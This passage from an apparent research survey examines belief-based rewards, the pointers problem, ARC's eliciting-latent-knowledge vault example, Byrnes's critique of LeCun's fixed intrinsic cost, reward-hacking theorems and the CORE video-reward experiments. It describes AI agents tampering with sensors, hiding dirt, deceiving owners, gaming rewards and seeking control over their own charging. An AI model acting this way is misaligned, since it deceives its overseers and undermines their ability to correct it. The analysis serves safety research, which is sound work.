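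Such a variable may have no counterpart in the AI's model or in the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The person may also never work out the variable's value, as when they care about the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. People can hold such values because they only need to evaluate what their choices affect. If u is a sum f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … and a choice affects only X₃, the person only has to compare f₃(X₃) across the options. Such choices therefore give no evidence about how the person values the other variables.

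The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. To build a belief-based reward, a designer would need a function φ that maps each state s in the agent's model to values of the person's variables. The reward for a belief b would then be Σₛ b(s) u(φ(s)), where u is the utility of those values. The textbook formula for rewarding beliefs hides the need for φ because it assumes that every state already has a reward.

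Even a complete record of the person's choices would not supply φ. Let o stand for everything the person will observe, and define a second utility function

u′(o, a) = Σₓ P(x | o, a) u(x)

where P is the probability according to the person's own model. For every action, the average of u′ equals the average of u, so a person who maximises one makes exactly the same choices as a person who maximises the other. Yet u′ refers only to what the person does and sees. Suppose a homeowner wants the dirt gone and believes that a floor that looks clean is clean. An AI that learned u′ from the homeowner's choices would predict all of them correctly, and it could still earn full reward by pushing the dirt under the rug.

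Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. People can't work out all the effects of an action, their models may predict those effects wrongly, and some actions may not fit into their models at all. As Wentworth notes, genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into any concept people had in earlier centuries.

### Objections and clarifications

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a stronger version of the ghost example in response to readers who saw no problem, since nobody has to make ghosts happy if there are none. In this version, a society justifies honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the same rules without the explanation, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or try to work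 out which rules they would have adopted anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction. An AI that serves them can't look up the answer in their utility function, because that function doesn't specify what to do in a world without ghosts.

Demski also separates several problems that people tend to discuss under the same name. One is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean for them to judge better than they do. Another is that people's behaviour fits many goals. For example, someone who pursues a goal competently behaves like someone who pursues the opposite goal and always makes mistakes, and preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second account. An AI that is still learning what people value may also have a reason to change those values to ones that are easier to satisfy. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about a further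 problem, that the AI's ontology (the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world) may differ from a person's.

His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists instead think the symptoms reinforce one another, with no separate condition behind them. An AI with a detailed model of the symptoms might have no variable for depression, even though people want it to reduce depression. The AI would fail these people if it merely convinced them that depression had gone. It would also do worse than it could if it gave up its detailed model and used theirs.

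Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail safely instead of using the least bad one. He suggests that an AI should use a model that people have reason to believe tracks what they care about, even if they can't follow it. In the same way, a patient may accept that a psychiatrist with an excellent record judges depression better than the patient does, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. The criterion is whether people expect the AI's estimate to match the truth. An AI that instead aimed to match people's own estimate could succeed by misleading them.

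This proposal replaces the explicit search for φ with people's judgement of whether the AI's model is trustworthy. That is more practical, but when nobody can check the outcomes, a designer has little evidence comparable to the publicly verifiable results that earned the psychiatrist trust.

A review posted below Wentworth's article criticises it for treating the person's model as fixed, even though people learn. The reviewer suggests a framework in which utility refers to a rough, permanent description of the world, and each detailed hypothesis comes with a mapping back to that description. The person can then change their mind about the details without losing track of what they value. This makes φ part of every hypothesis from the start, so the problem becomes choosing a permanent description loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be.

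### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a narrower version of the problem, in which the fact in question is easy to understand. In its example, an AI controls a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes the video so far from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

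Some of these actions will be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond but leave a fake on the pedestal, or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so people would approve. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI can find ways around them.

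They argue that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This is convincing for a picture placed in front of the camera, because the picture affects everything the camera records from then on. It is less convincing for a perfect fake, because training for prediction gives a model no reason to distinguish two situations that will always look the same, as the discussion of compressed states showed. A predictor that follows the theft step by step may still represent the swap, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

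If the predictor does represent the tampering, the designer can attach a reporter, an additional output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The designer hopes that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

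To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows that show which ones depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two different reporters could then come out of training:

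- The direct translator computes each variable in the person's net from the predictor's variables. It finds the coordinates of the diamond, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
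|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera obviously covered | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, picture of it in front of the camera, nobody notices | No | Yes | Yes |

The training examples all come from the first three rows, where neither reporter makes errors and both have the same loss, so the designer can't tell from the training data which one has been learned. If a few examples from the last row are included by mistake, training favours the human simulator. In a training set of 10,000 examples with 100 mistaken labels of this kind, the direct translator gets 100 answers "wrong" and the human simulator gets none wrong.

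If the mapping in a belief-based reward works like the human simulator, the AI gets full reward for any trick that would fool a person, such as putting a picture in front of the camera. The AI gains nothing from the picture if the mapping works like the direct translator.

Much of the report is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The breaker needs only one consistent situation, however unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. They defend the Bayes nets on the same grounds, arguing that real networks will be messier but a method that fails in a simple case isn't a solution. They consider richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and argue that none of the versions they tried is enough. For example, a penalty on complexity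 favours whichever reporter is simpler, but if the predictor's model is very unlike a person's, translating it could take more computation than simulating the person.

### What later work has and has not settled

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page that the research group EleutherAI wrote a few years after the report, still describes a lack of surefire ways to understand what trained models believe, and notes that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model.

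In Prasad and colleagues' experiments with probes as rewards, the model's internal state contained usable information about truth that its written grades left out, as the vault example assumes. But Gemini supplied the labels, so a probe that detects false claims would have scored almost the same as one that detects claims Gemini would call false. Checking labels by hand can distinguish the two probes only where people can find Gemini's mistakes.

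Researchers can create cases in which the labellers are wrong but the correct answer is known. For example, a simulated vault can record where the diamond is. Researchers could train a reporter on labels from people who see only the video, then compare its answers with that record in scenes designed to fool those people. A reporter that passed would probably be reliable on similar tricks. It might still fail on a trick that nobody thought to include, which is the case that most concerns Christiano and colleagues.

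A more basic difficulty with world models for video and robots is that their predictions can lose the information a reporter needs. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the encoder's features contained information about a hidden ball, but the predictor's output soon lost that information. A reporter attached to that output couldn't have given the right answer about the ball, however it was trained.

### LeCun's fixed cost

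The same difficulty appears in a well-known proposal for building capable agents. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, outlines an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts abstract future states, and an actor searches for actions that lead to states with a low cost. Cost is reward with the sign reversed. In the notation of LeCun's slides from April 2022, the agent looks for actions a that minimise

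Σₜ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The cost C has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. The trainable critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states, much as DreamerV3's critic estimates future reward. A separate module, the configurator, can adjust the cost for different tasks, perhaps by changing the weights of several basic drives.

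LeCun's cost is a belief-based reward, because its input is the perceived state or a predicted one. Some of the drives he lists are easy to write down. For example, the cost can rise when a robot's battery reading is low. Other drives are social, such as finding it pleasant to perceive joy in nearby people and unpleasant to perceive their pain. To hard-wire these, a programmer would need to know how the learned state represents another person's joy or pain.

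In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write this part. He collects every specific detail LeCun's paper gives about the intrinsic cost and finds only a few sentence fragments about the social drives. More broadly, he says it is an open problem to write any intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect an agent that is controllable or caring and also capable enough for difficult scientific work.

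Since LeCun doesn't say how to implement the social drives, Byrnes tries a plausible method. People watch frames from the robot's video and rate each one out of 10 on five questions, such as whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. The developer then freezes the network and makes it part of the intrinsic cost.

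Byrnes asks how this network would score a room full of people strapped into beds on morphine and heroin drips, who keep thanking the robot for the drugs. They are in the robot's company, interact with it, seem joyful, praise it and feel no pain. If the five ratings count equally, the scene scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40, the best possible total. A pleasant family dinner might get 10 + 7 + 10 + 2 − 0 = 29. This could happen even if the ratings were perfectly accurate and the network reproduced them without error, because they measure things that usually accompany people's welfare but are all present here without it.

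Byrnes describes two steps at which the agent's motivation could go wrong, though he doesn't predict that it would actually buy straps and heroin. The frozen network has to extend people's ratings to situations unlike any they rated, and the critic has to extend past costs to plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases the agent's search may favour situations that get an unusually good score by mistake.

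The easy drives can give an agent reasons to seek control. An agent that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to take over its own charging if it expects that people might not recharge it. The same goes for avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity. Removing these drives may not be possible, since an agent might need curiosity to learn at all, and many useful goals give similar reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well wouldn't necessarily make it kind in return, because people who return kindness have social drives that the agent may lack.

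These arguments establish that LeCun's paper doesn't supply the cost function that its claims about controllable, empathetic machines depend on. In the comments on his post, Byrnes makes the stronger claim that the proposal would almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill us. His examples support this less well. They show that a plausible cost function can give its best score to a terrible situation, but how often agents would find and choose such situations depends on their abilities and on what else people train them to do.

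### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost is computed from the world model's latent variables, whereas Byrnes's example scored video frames. Byrnes agreed that using latent variables might help the network extend its ratings to new situations, but he doubted that it would remove the problem. It could also make labelling harder, because a latent state may record how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone in the scene feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on whether the agent's state currently emphasises the physical wellbeing or the distress, which labellers can't see.

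Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost can use latent variables whose meanings keep changing as the world model learns. Suppose the cost includes a term for entry 12 of the latent state, which is high when people nearby are in pain. After another month of learning, the model represents pain through a different combination of entries, and entry 12 now reflects how noisy the room is. The cost function hasn't changed, so the agent now avoids noise and ignores pain. DreamerV3 handles such changes by continuing to train its reward predictor alongside the encoder. LeCun rules out such training for the intrinsic cost because he wants it to be immutable, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

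Another commenter replied that immutability is a matter of degree. If the world model learned slowly enough, developers could update the cost between versions of the agent, and people would have time to understand what had changed. The commenter thought the most abstract parts of the model might have to stay nearly constant for about five years at a time. This would work in principle, but an agent whose concepts barely change for years would struggle with the new science that Byrnes and LeCun both want such agents to do. The commenter also suggested networks that translate the model's states into text. These would be reporters in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and a designer would have to find out whether their text describes the model's state or only what a person would expect to read.

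*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes additions to H-JEPA, the "hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture". The main one is an "Altruism Controller" that keeps statistics on how much the social and self-interested parts of the cost usually contribute to the agent's plans. A self-interested concern such as saving energy might dominate small movements, like opening a cupboard, but the social part should normally matter more in a day-long plan. If self-interest contributes unusually strongly to such a plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider. The post also suggests extra critics that assess whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines.

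The post admits that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it, that people disagree about the standards, and that it is unclear whether a network could learn them by imitation. A commenter said they had no idea what code would match the description. Even with better code, the controller would check only how much of a plan's appeal comes from the social part of the cost, not whether that part is correct. The plan to put people on drips appeals almost entirely because of its high social scores, so the controller would treat it as unusually altruistic. Such a controller could guard against selfish drives outweighing social ones, but only if the social drives were already good.

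*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) is more favourable. It argues that the design makes an agent easier to understand, because the agent plans explicitly through predicted states. An overseer could check a plan for catastrophic states before letting the agent carry it out. Commenters replied that the states would still be large collections of unlabelled numbers, and that training the modules together might blur the boundaries between them. Having separate modules does help, since an overseer knows where the plan is stored and which module scores it. But recognising a catastrophe in a predicted state requires finding the right variable, just as rewarding a good outcome does.

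One commenter there read LeCun as relying on safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, and improving them through experience, instead of trying to specify human values completely in advance. This is reasonable for mistakes that people notice in time, but it protects people less when the mistake makes the outcome look good, as in the vault example.

Researchers have since built parts of this architecture. V-JEPA 2-AC and the other robot planners described earlier search for actions with a learned world model, and Destrade and colleagues' learned distance serves partly as the critic. In each of these systems, however, the cost is based on a goal that a person supplies for the task. None of them has a permanent drive concerned with people's welfare, so their results don't bear on Byrnes's main objection. More recently, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) adapted the training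 of embedding predictors to language models in *LLM-JEPA*. This method is for learning better representations, which is a different part of the design.

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because human brains contain some mechanism that makes most people care about others. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, of which only a fraction would matter for AI. Nobody knows what those lines are. He adds that the human example isn't conclusive, because developing kindness might also require a human body and a childhood among other people.

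### Would capable learners arrive at the same concepts?

Finding the right variable would be much easier if capable learners tended to form similar concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gives the basic argument for it. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would predict better if it recognised this pattern. If the hypothesis holds for the things people value, an accurate world model would already contain a variable close to the one the designer wants, and a modest number of labels might be enough to find it.

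Experiments give this idea some support for simple physical facts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recovered positions accurately from the latent states of three differently trained world models, although velocity was harder to recover. Probes on language models need only a small number of labels, which also supports the idea. Language models also usually understand ordinary requests. If someone asks for the butter, a capable assistant picks out the butter on the table without needing a mathematical definition.

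An AI's understanding of a request is weaker evidence than it seems, because "understanding" can mean two things. The AI's concept may pick out the same things in the world as the person's, or the AI may only be good at predicting how people use and react to the word. In ordinary cases both lead to the same behaviour, but they could lead to different behaviour when the AI finds an unusual way to satisfy a request, such as a design for a fusion power generator that meets every stated requirement but lacks a safety feature the person took for granted.

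Even if an AI has exactly the right concept of what people want, its reward still has to refer to that concept. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximise how often they press a button, and promises to press it in return for a generator design. The AI may understand that the person wants a safe generator, but it can still earn the reward with an unsafe one, as long as the person doesn't notice the defect before pressing the button.

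The experiments on compressed states by Tan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues count against the hypothesis, because what each model kept depended heavily on its training. These models were small, and larger ones may have room to keep more. But if the effect persists in larger models, a designer can't assume that an accurate model contains the needed variable just because the variable seems natural to a person.

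Depression is a harder case for the hypothesis than trees. A person with limited memory and attention may need one variable to summarize the symptoms, but a more powerful learner can track each symptom and so has less need for the shared concept. Similarly, a robot that tracks crumbs, grease, dust and bacteria separately might not need a single variable for "clean", and people may disagree about how to combine these measurements into one. Convergence therefore seems most likely for objects and their locations, and less likely for concepts such as well-being or consent, which matter most in Byrnes's examples.

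Convergence also wouldn't tell the designer which of two natural variables a reward depends on. An AI that lives among people will predict better if it represents what they believe, so its model may contain one variable for whether the floor is clean and another for whether the owner thinks it is. Suppose the two agree in 990 of 1,000 labelled rooms. If the labels come from what the owner thinks, they fit the second variable perfectly and the first in only 99 percent of cases. If someone lifts the rug in the other ten rooms and corrects the labels, the first variable fits perfectly instead. If these are the only two candidates, ten well-chosen labels help more than thousands of ordinary ones. The designer can get such labels for dirt under a rug, but not for an outcome nobody can check.

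## How optimisation finds errors in the reward mapping

When two variables in the latent state agree in every labelled example, the labels give no evidence about which one the reward should depend on. The fitting method then determines how much weight each variable gets. The training data can't reveal a mistake in these weights, but an agent that searches for high reward may find one.

### Two entries that always move together

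Suppose a cleaning robot's latent state has one entry, x₁, for how clean the kitchen is and another, x₂, for how clean the garage is. The designer cares only about the kitchen, so the true reward is x₁. In the training recordings, people cleaned both rooms together, so the two entries were always equal. The reward mapping is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it matches every label as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1.

A common way to choose among equally good fits is to take the weights with the smallest sum of squares, w₁² + w₂². This gives each entry a weight of 0.5, with a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for the correct weights of 1 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent from zero reaches the same answer because it adjusts both weights equally at every step. The mapping then makes no errors on the training recordings, or on any others in which the rooms are equally clean.

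However, the robot can clean the rooms separately. One unit of effort raises either the kitchen's entry by 1 or the garage's by 3, because the garage is nearly empty.

| Choice | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Score from the mapping | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clean the garage | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The robot cleans the garage and earns a true reward of 0. Choosing a room at random would have earned 0.5 on average, so optimising the mapping's output did worse than chance. Cleaning the garage is harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same if the second entry stood for whether the owner thinks the kitchen is clean, and the robot would then deceive the owner instead of cleaning the kitchen.

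How much error the designer can tolerate depends on what the robot can do. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, cleaning the kitchen scores 0.9 and cleaning the garage 0.3, so the robot does the right job. But if it found a way to raise the second entry by 10 for the same effort, it would score 1.0 and neglect the kitchen again. A small error is therefore harmless only until the agent finds an easy way to exploit it, which is more likely with a more capable agent or a longer search.

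One recording of a clean kitchen and a dirty garage would correct the weights, because its label of 1 forces w₁ to be 1 and w₂ to be 0. But a real latent state may have thousands of entries, and the recordings will leave many combinations of them untested.

### A reward on latent states is still a proxy

If E is the encoder and R the reward mapping, the reward after a history h is R(E(h)). This function of the history stands in for the true reward, so it is an ordinary proxy reward. Everitt and colleagues warn about misread belief states, which are one way such a proxy can fail. General results about proxy rewards also apply where their assumptions hold.

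Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its total under another. The two reward functions are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are "unhackable" if an agent can never raise its score on one while lowering its score on the other.

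In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the true reward is 1 for each room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom equally is safe, because it never scores one set of rooms above another with a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although those two together are worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

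### Two theorems and a correction

The first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total reward. The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain a policy and all its slight variations.

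The safe proxy for the attic and bedroom is no longer safe when a robot can act randomly. One robot always cleans the attic alone, which earns 1 from both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.9 from the proxy but 1.8 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. The proxy gives the same score to cleaning the attic with or without the kitchen, so even a small chance of doing nothing puts the second robot's score below the first's. A similar example exists for any two reward functions if neither is constant and one gives two policies the same score while the other does not.

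The second theorem is more encouraging. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, then for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with it, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently. In its original form, the theorem required only that at least two policies on the list differ in their visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted.

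*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this condition is too weak, and that the visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. The simplest counterexample is a list of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. A proxy can rank the two policies correctly, rank them in reverse or tie them, and none of these gives the partner described in the theorem. With three policies whose visit counts don't lie on a line, a proxy can tie one pair and still distinguish the third policy from them. This small correction leaves the broader conclusions of Skalse and colleagues intact. The corrected theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may not have found it.

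### How far the theorems reach

The definition is strict because it counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely an agent is to find it, so a pair of hackable rewards can be harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that two reward functions would also be hackable if some policy had a low proxy score and a very high true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might give a low score to a policy that solves climate change, but it isn't a problem if the robot only washes dishes.

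Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a weaker definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The garage example meets this definition too. People who spend one unit of effort to get both rooms equally clean raise each entry by 0.75. In their recordings the proxy and the true reward are identical, so the correlation is perfect. The robot that maximises the proxy gets a true reward of 0, compared with their 0.75.

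The 2022 theorems require finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A learned latent state usually breaks the first requirement because it is a list of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. A reward computed from it can also break the second by depending on the whole history. Treating the belief state as the state of the environment removes the dependence on history but still leaves infinitely many states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partially observable problems to future work, and notes that solving the continuous case may also solve the partially observable one.

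The argument with the attic and kitchen also applies to rewards on latent states, because it uses only averages. It works even if there are infinitely many states or the reward depends on the past. It does require that the agent can choose at random between whole policies and that the reward function stays fixed. If the encoder keeps learning, the same history can earn different rewards at different times, and the argument no longer applies directly. While the encoder and mapping stay fixed, there is little reason to expect a reward on latent states to be an exception to the first theorem.

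Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe setting and checking that policy before deployment. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. They describe 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good early results can therefore give a designer false confidence in a reward.

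### Training a generator against a fixed latent reward

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, observed this kind of failure with a reward computed from latent states. They optimised Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which generates short videos from text. It starts with random noise and removes it in many steps, working on a compressed description of the video. A decoder then turns that description into pixels. Decoding takes a lot of computation, so their reward model scores the partly finished description directly.

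The reward model takes features from the eighth block of the generator's own network, combines them into one vector, and passes that through a small network to get a number ℓ. The score is σ(ℓ), which lies between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of videos labelled as better and worse, using the loss

−ln σ(ℓ_better − ℓ_worse)

which is small when the better video gets a much higher ℓ. On pairs that it had not trained on, the model picked the better video 76.4 percent of the time. They then froze the reward model's own weights and trained the generator to raise its score.

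In a run without any safeguard, the score came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur after 15 updates, showed grid-like patterns by 24 and had collapsed by 100. In another run, the generator also had to keep performing its original training task on real videos, which anchored it to them. The decline was slower:

| Updates | Reward | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Mean score of generated videos | Mean score of real videos |
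|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 0.666 | 0.551 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 0.753 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 0.781 | 0.540 |

The generated videos moved to a region of the reward model's feature space where it gave high scores without having seen any examples. In one set of samples, only 1.3 percent of each video's nearest neighbours came from the other group, real or generated. The real videos covered the whole range of scores, while the generated ones lay beyond the high-scoring end. Similarly, the garage robot cleaned one room without the other, a combination missing from its training data. The video generator could also have raised its reward by changing how the features represent every video, because the reward model reads them from the generator's own network, which training kept changing. But the scores for real videos stayed nearly constant during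 training, which suggests that this wasn't the main cause.

Su and colleagues' figures for a fixed reward are not all consistent. In a separate comparison of methods, image quality was only 60.0 after 500 updates, with almost no loss of motion. Their curve for an anchored run shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. Image quality fell in both tables, but exactly how that fall relates to rising reward is uncertain.

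The researchers also tried reward models that read other blocks of the network, and counted how many updates each lasted before fewer than 30 percent of videos had clear motion. The model reading block 8 lasted longest, at 850 updates. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was only a rough guide to how long a model would last. The model reading block 16 was 71.6 percent accurate and lasted 290 updates, while the one reading block 4 was 68.2 percent accurate and lasted 420. A designer who chose a reward mapping by its accuracy on held-out examples could therefore pick one that fails sooner under optimisation.

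### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

The remedy, CORE, repeatedly updates the reward model on the generator's newest output. Between two updates of the generator, the reward model gets up to ten of its own. It learns from a good real video, a poor real video and a generated one, with the loss

softplus(ℓ_generated − ℓ_good) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ_poor − ℓ_good)

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The first term trains the model to score the good real video above the generated one. If this were the only term, the model could succeed by spotting the generator's typical flaws, and its score would then measure whether a video is real, not whether it is good. The second term prevents this by also making it distinguish good real videos from poor ones.

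The generator's objective also changes, so that a higher score brings no further benefit once its video scores as well as a matching real video. An added term keeps the features of the two videos close, and the generator continues its original training on real videos.

Refitting the reward model was not enough without also changing the generator's objective. When Su and colleagues kept a fixed target score and left out the feature-matching term, the share of videos with clear motion first rose to 84–90 percent, then fell to 17–19 percent. The generator had learned to make nearly still videos, which score well on frame-to-frame consistency.

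With the full method, 87 percent of videos had clear motion at step 600, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. Image quality was 64.4, below the original generator's 67.9. Su and colleagues also list two runs that appear to use the same objective but averaged only 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step. The evidence that CORE prevents a collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

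An agent may not go wrong as quickly as the video generator. The generator directly produces the latent description that the reward model scores, and its training follows the slope of the reward with respect to that description. A cleaning robot can only change its latent state by acting, and the house limits which states it can reach. The mapping could have the same fault, but the robot might take much longer to find it or never find it. CORE's remedy would also be harder to apply. The video reward model could treat every generated video as worse than a good real one, but a robot's newest result may be a perfectly clean house, so somebody would have to keep inspecting and labelling the new situations that the robot produces.

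### Scoring finished videos

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also optimised generators in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, but their reward scores the finished video rather than a latent state. Their generators make videos of robots carrying out instructions and can serve as world models. Neither this study nor Su and colleagues' tested an agent that acts in a world and is rewarded for its beliefs.

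Li and colleagues first trained generators against two existing scorers for general video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards mostly stayed within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved. Some flawed videos still scored well. In some of these, blur, shadows or objects in front of the action hid physical defects, and one such video got 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. In others, the robot barely moved, the background had become too simple to contain many errors, or the action resembled the instruction but broke the laws of physics. Su and colleagues' collapsed generator also produced very little motion, which leaves a scorer few errors to penalise.

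The new reward system uses a general model that can interpret both images and text. It first describes 32 frames without having received the instruction, which makes it less likely to report the requested action when that action didn't happen. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the list with the video, looks again at doubtful frames, and consults software that tracks moving points and a world model that measures how surprising the video is. From the resulting judgments, a formula calculates a provisional reward:

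(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

Here T is task completion, P is physical plausibility and V is visual quality, each with a maximum of 1. A generator could earn a reward of 0.30 by making clear, plausible videos in which the robot fails at the task, because such videos have T = 0 and P = V = 1.

Li and colleagues therefore added a rule that sets the reward to 0 if the evidence establishes that the task failed, or if something essential can't be seen. The second condition removes the benefit of hiding a mistake. If the evaluation breaks down, for instance because a tool fails, the system discards the result instead of scoring it 0.

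The researchers tested the system on 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave a positive reward to all 60 bad clips. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a scorer that rates videos on a continuous scale will rarely return exactly 0. A more telling comparison is between versions of the new system:

| Version, using the model Doubao 2.1 Pro | Bad clips with a positive reward (of 60) | Good clips with no reward (of 20) |
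|---|---|---|
| Simple request for a score | 50 | 1 |
| All the added checks, but not the rule | 48 | 3 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

The added checks alone had little effect on this measure, but the rule eliminated the errors. With another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the rule reduced bad clips with a positive reward from 51 to 3. However, automatic labels determined which clips counted as bad, and Li and colleagues had used the same clips to revise the system through 16 versions. The system may do worse on clips it wasn't adjusted for, especially those from a generator trained against it for a long time.

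Training with this reward raised three generators' scores on questions about robot tasks by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100. The gain can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Li and colleagues also changed how the generators explored different videos and didn't run a matched comparison of reward designs.

A belief-based reward could use a similar rule for things the agent can't see. The earlier mapping that gave a reward only when the robot was at least 99 percent sure the floor was clean works this way, because a robot that hides the floor from its camera becomes less certain and loses the reward. Like Li and colleagues' rule, it depends on recognising uncertainty, so a mapping that confidently misinterprets an unfamiliar belief state would still give the reward.

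### What older cases say about internal-state rewards

Most reports of specification gaming involve agents in games or simulators. Amodei and colleagues described it as a practical research problem in 2016, and Krakovna and colleagues published a long list of cases in 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-wrote, presents 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented.

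An agent can game its reward because the reward itself is flawed or because the environment contains bugs and omissions that let the agent avoid the challenge, and these two kinds of gaming overlap. For a designer considering a belief-based reward, this distinction is less useful than knowing whether an accurate internal state would have prevented the problem.

| Case | What the agent did | Source of the problem | Would a reward on an accurate internal state help? |
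|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Circled in a lagoon to hit the same targets | The score counted targets, not progress | Not if it still counted targets |
| *NetHack* | Stayed on early levels and killed monsters | The score paid for kills as well as progress | Not if it still used the score |
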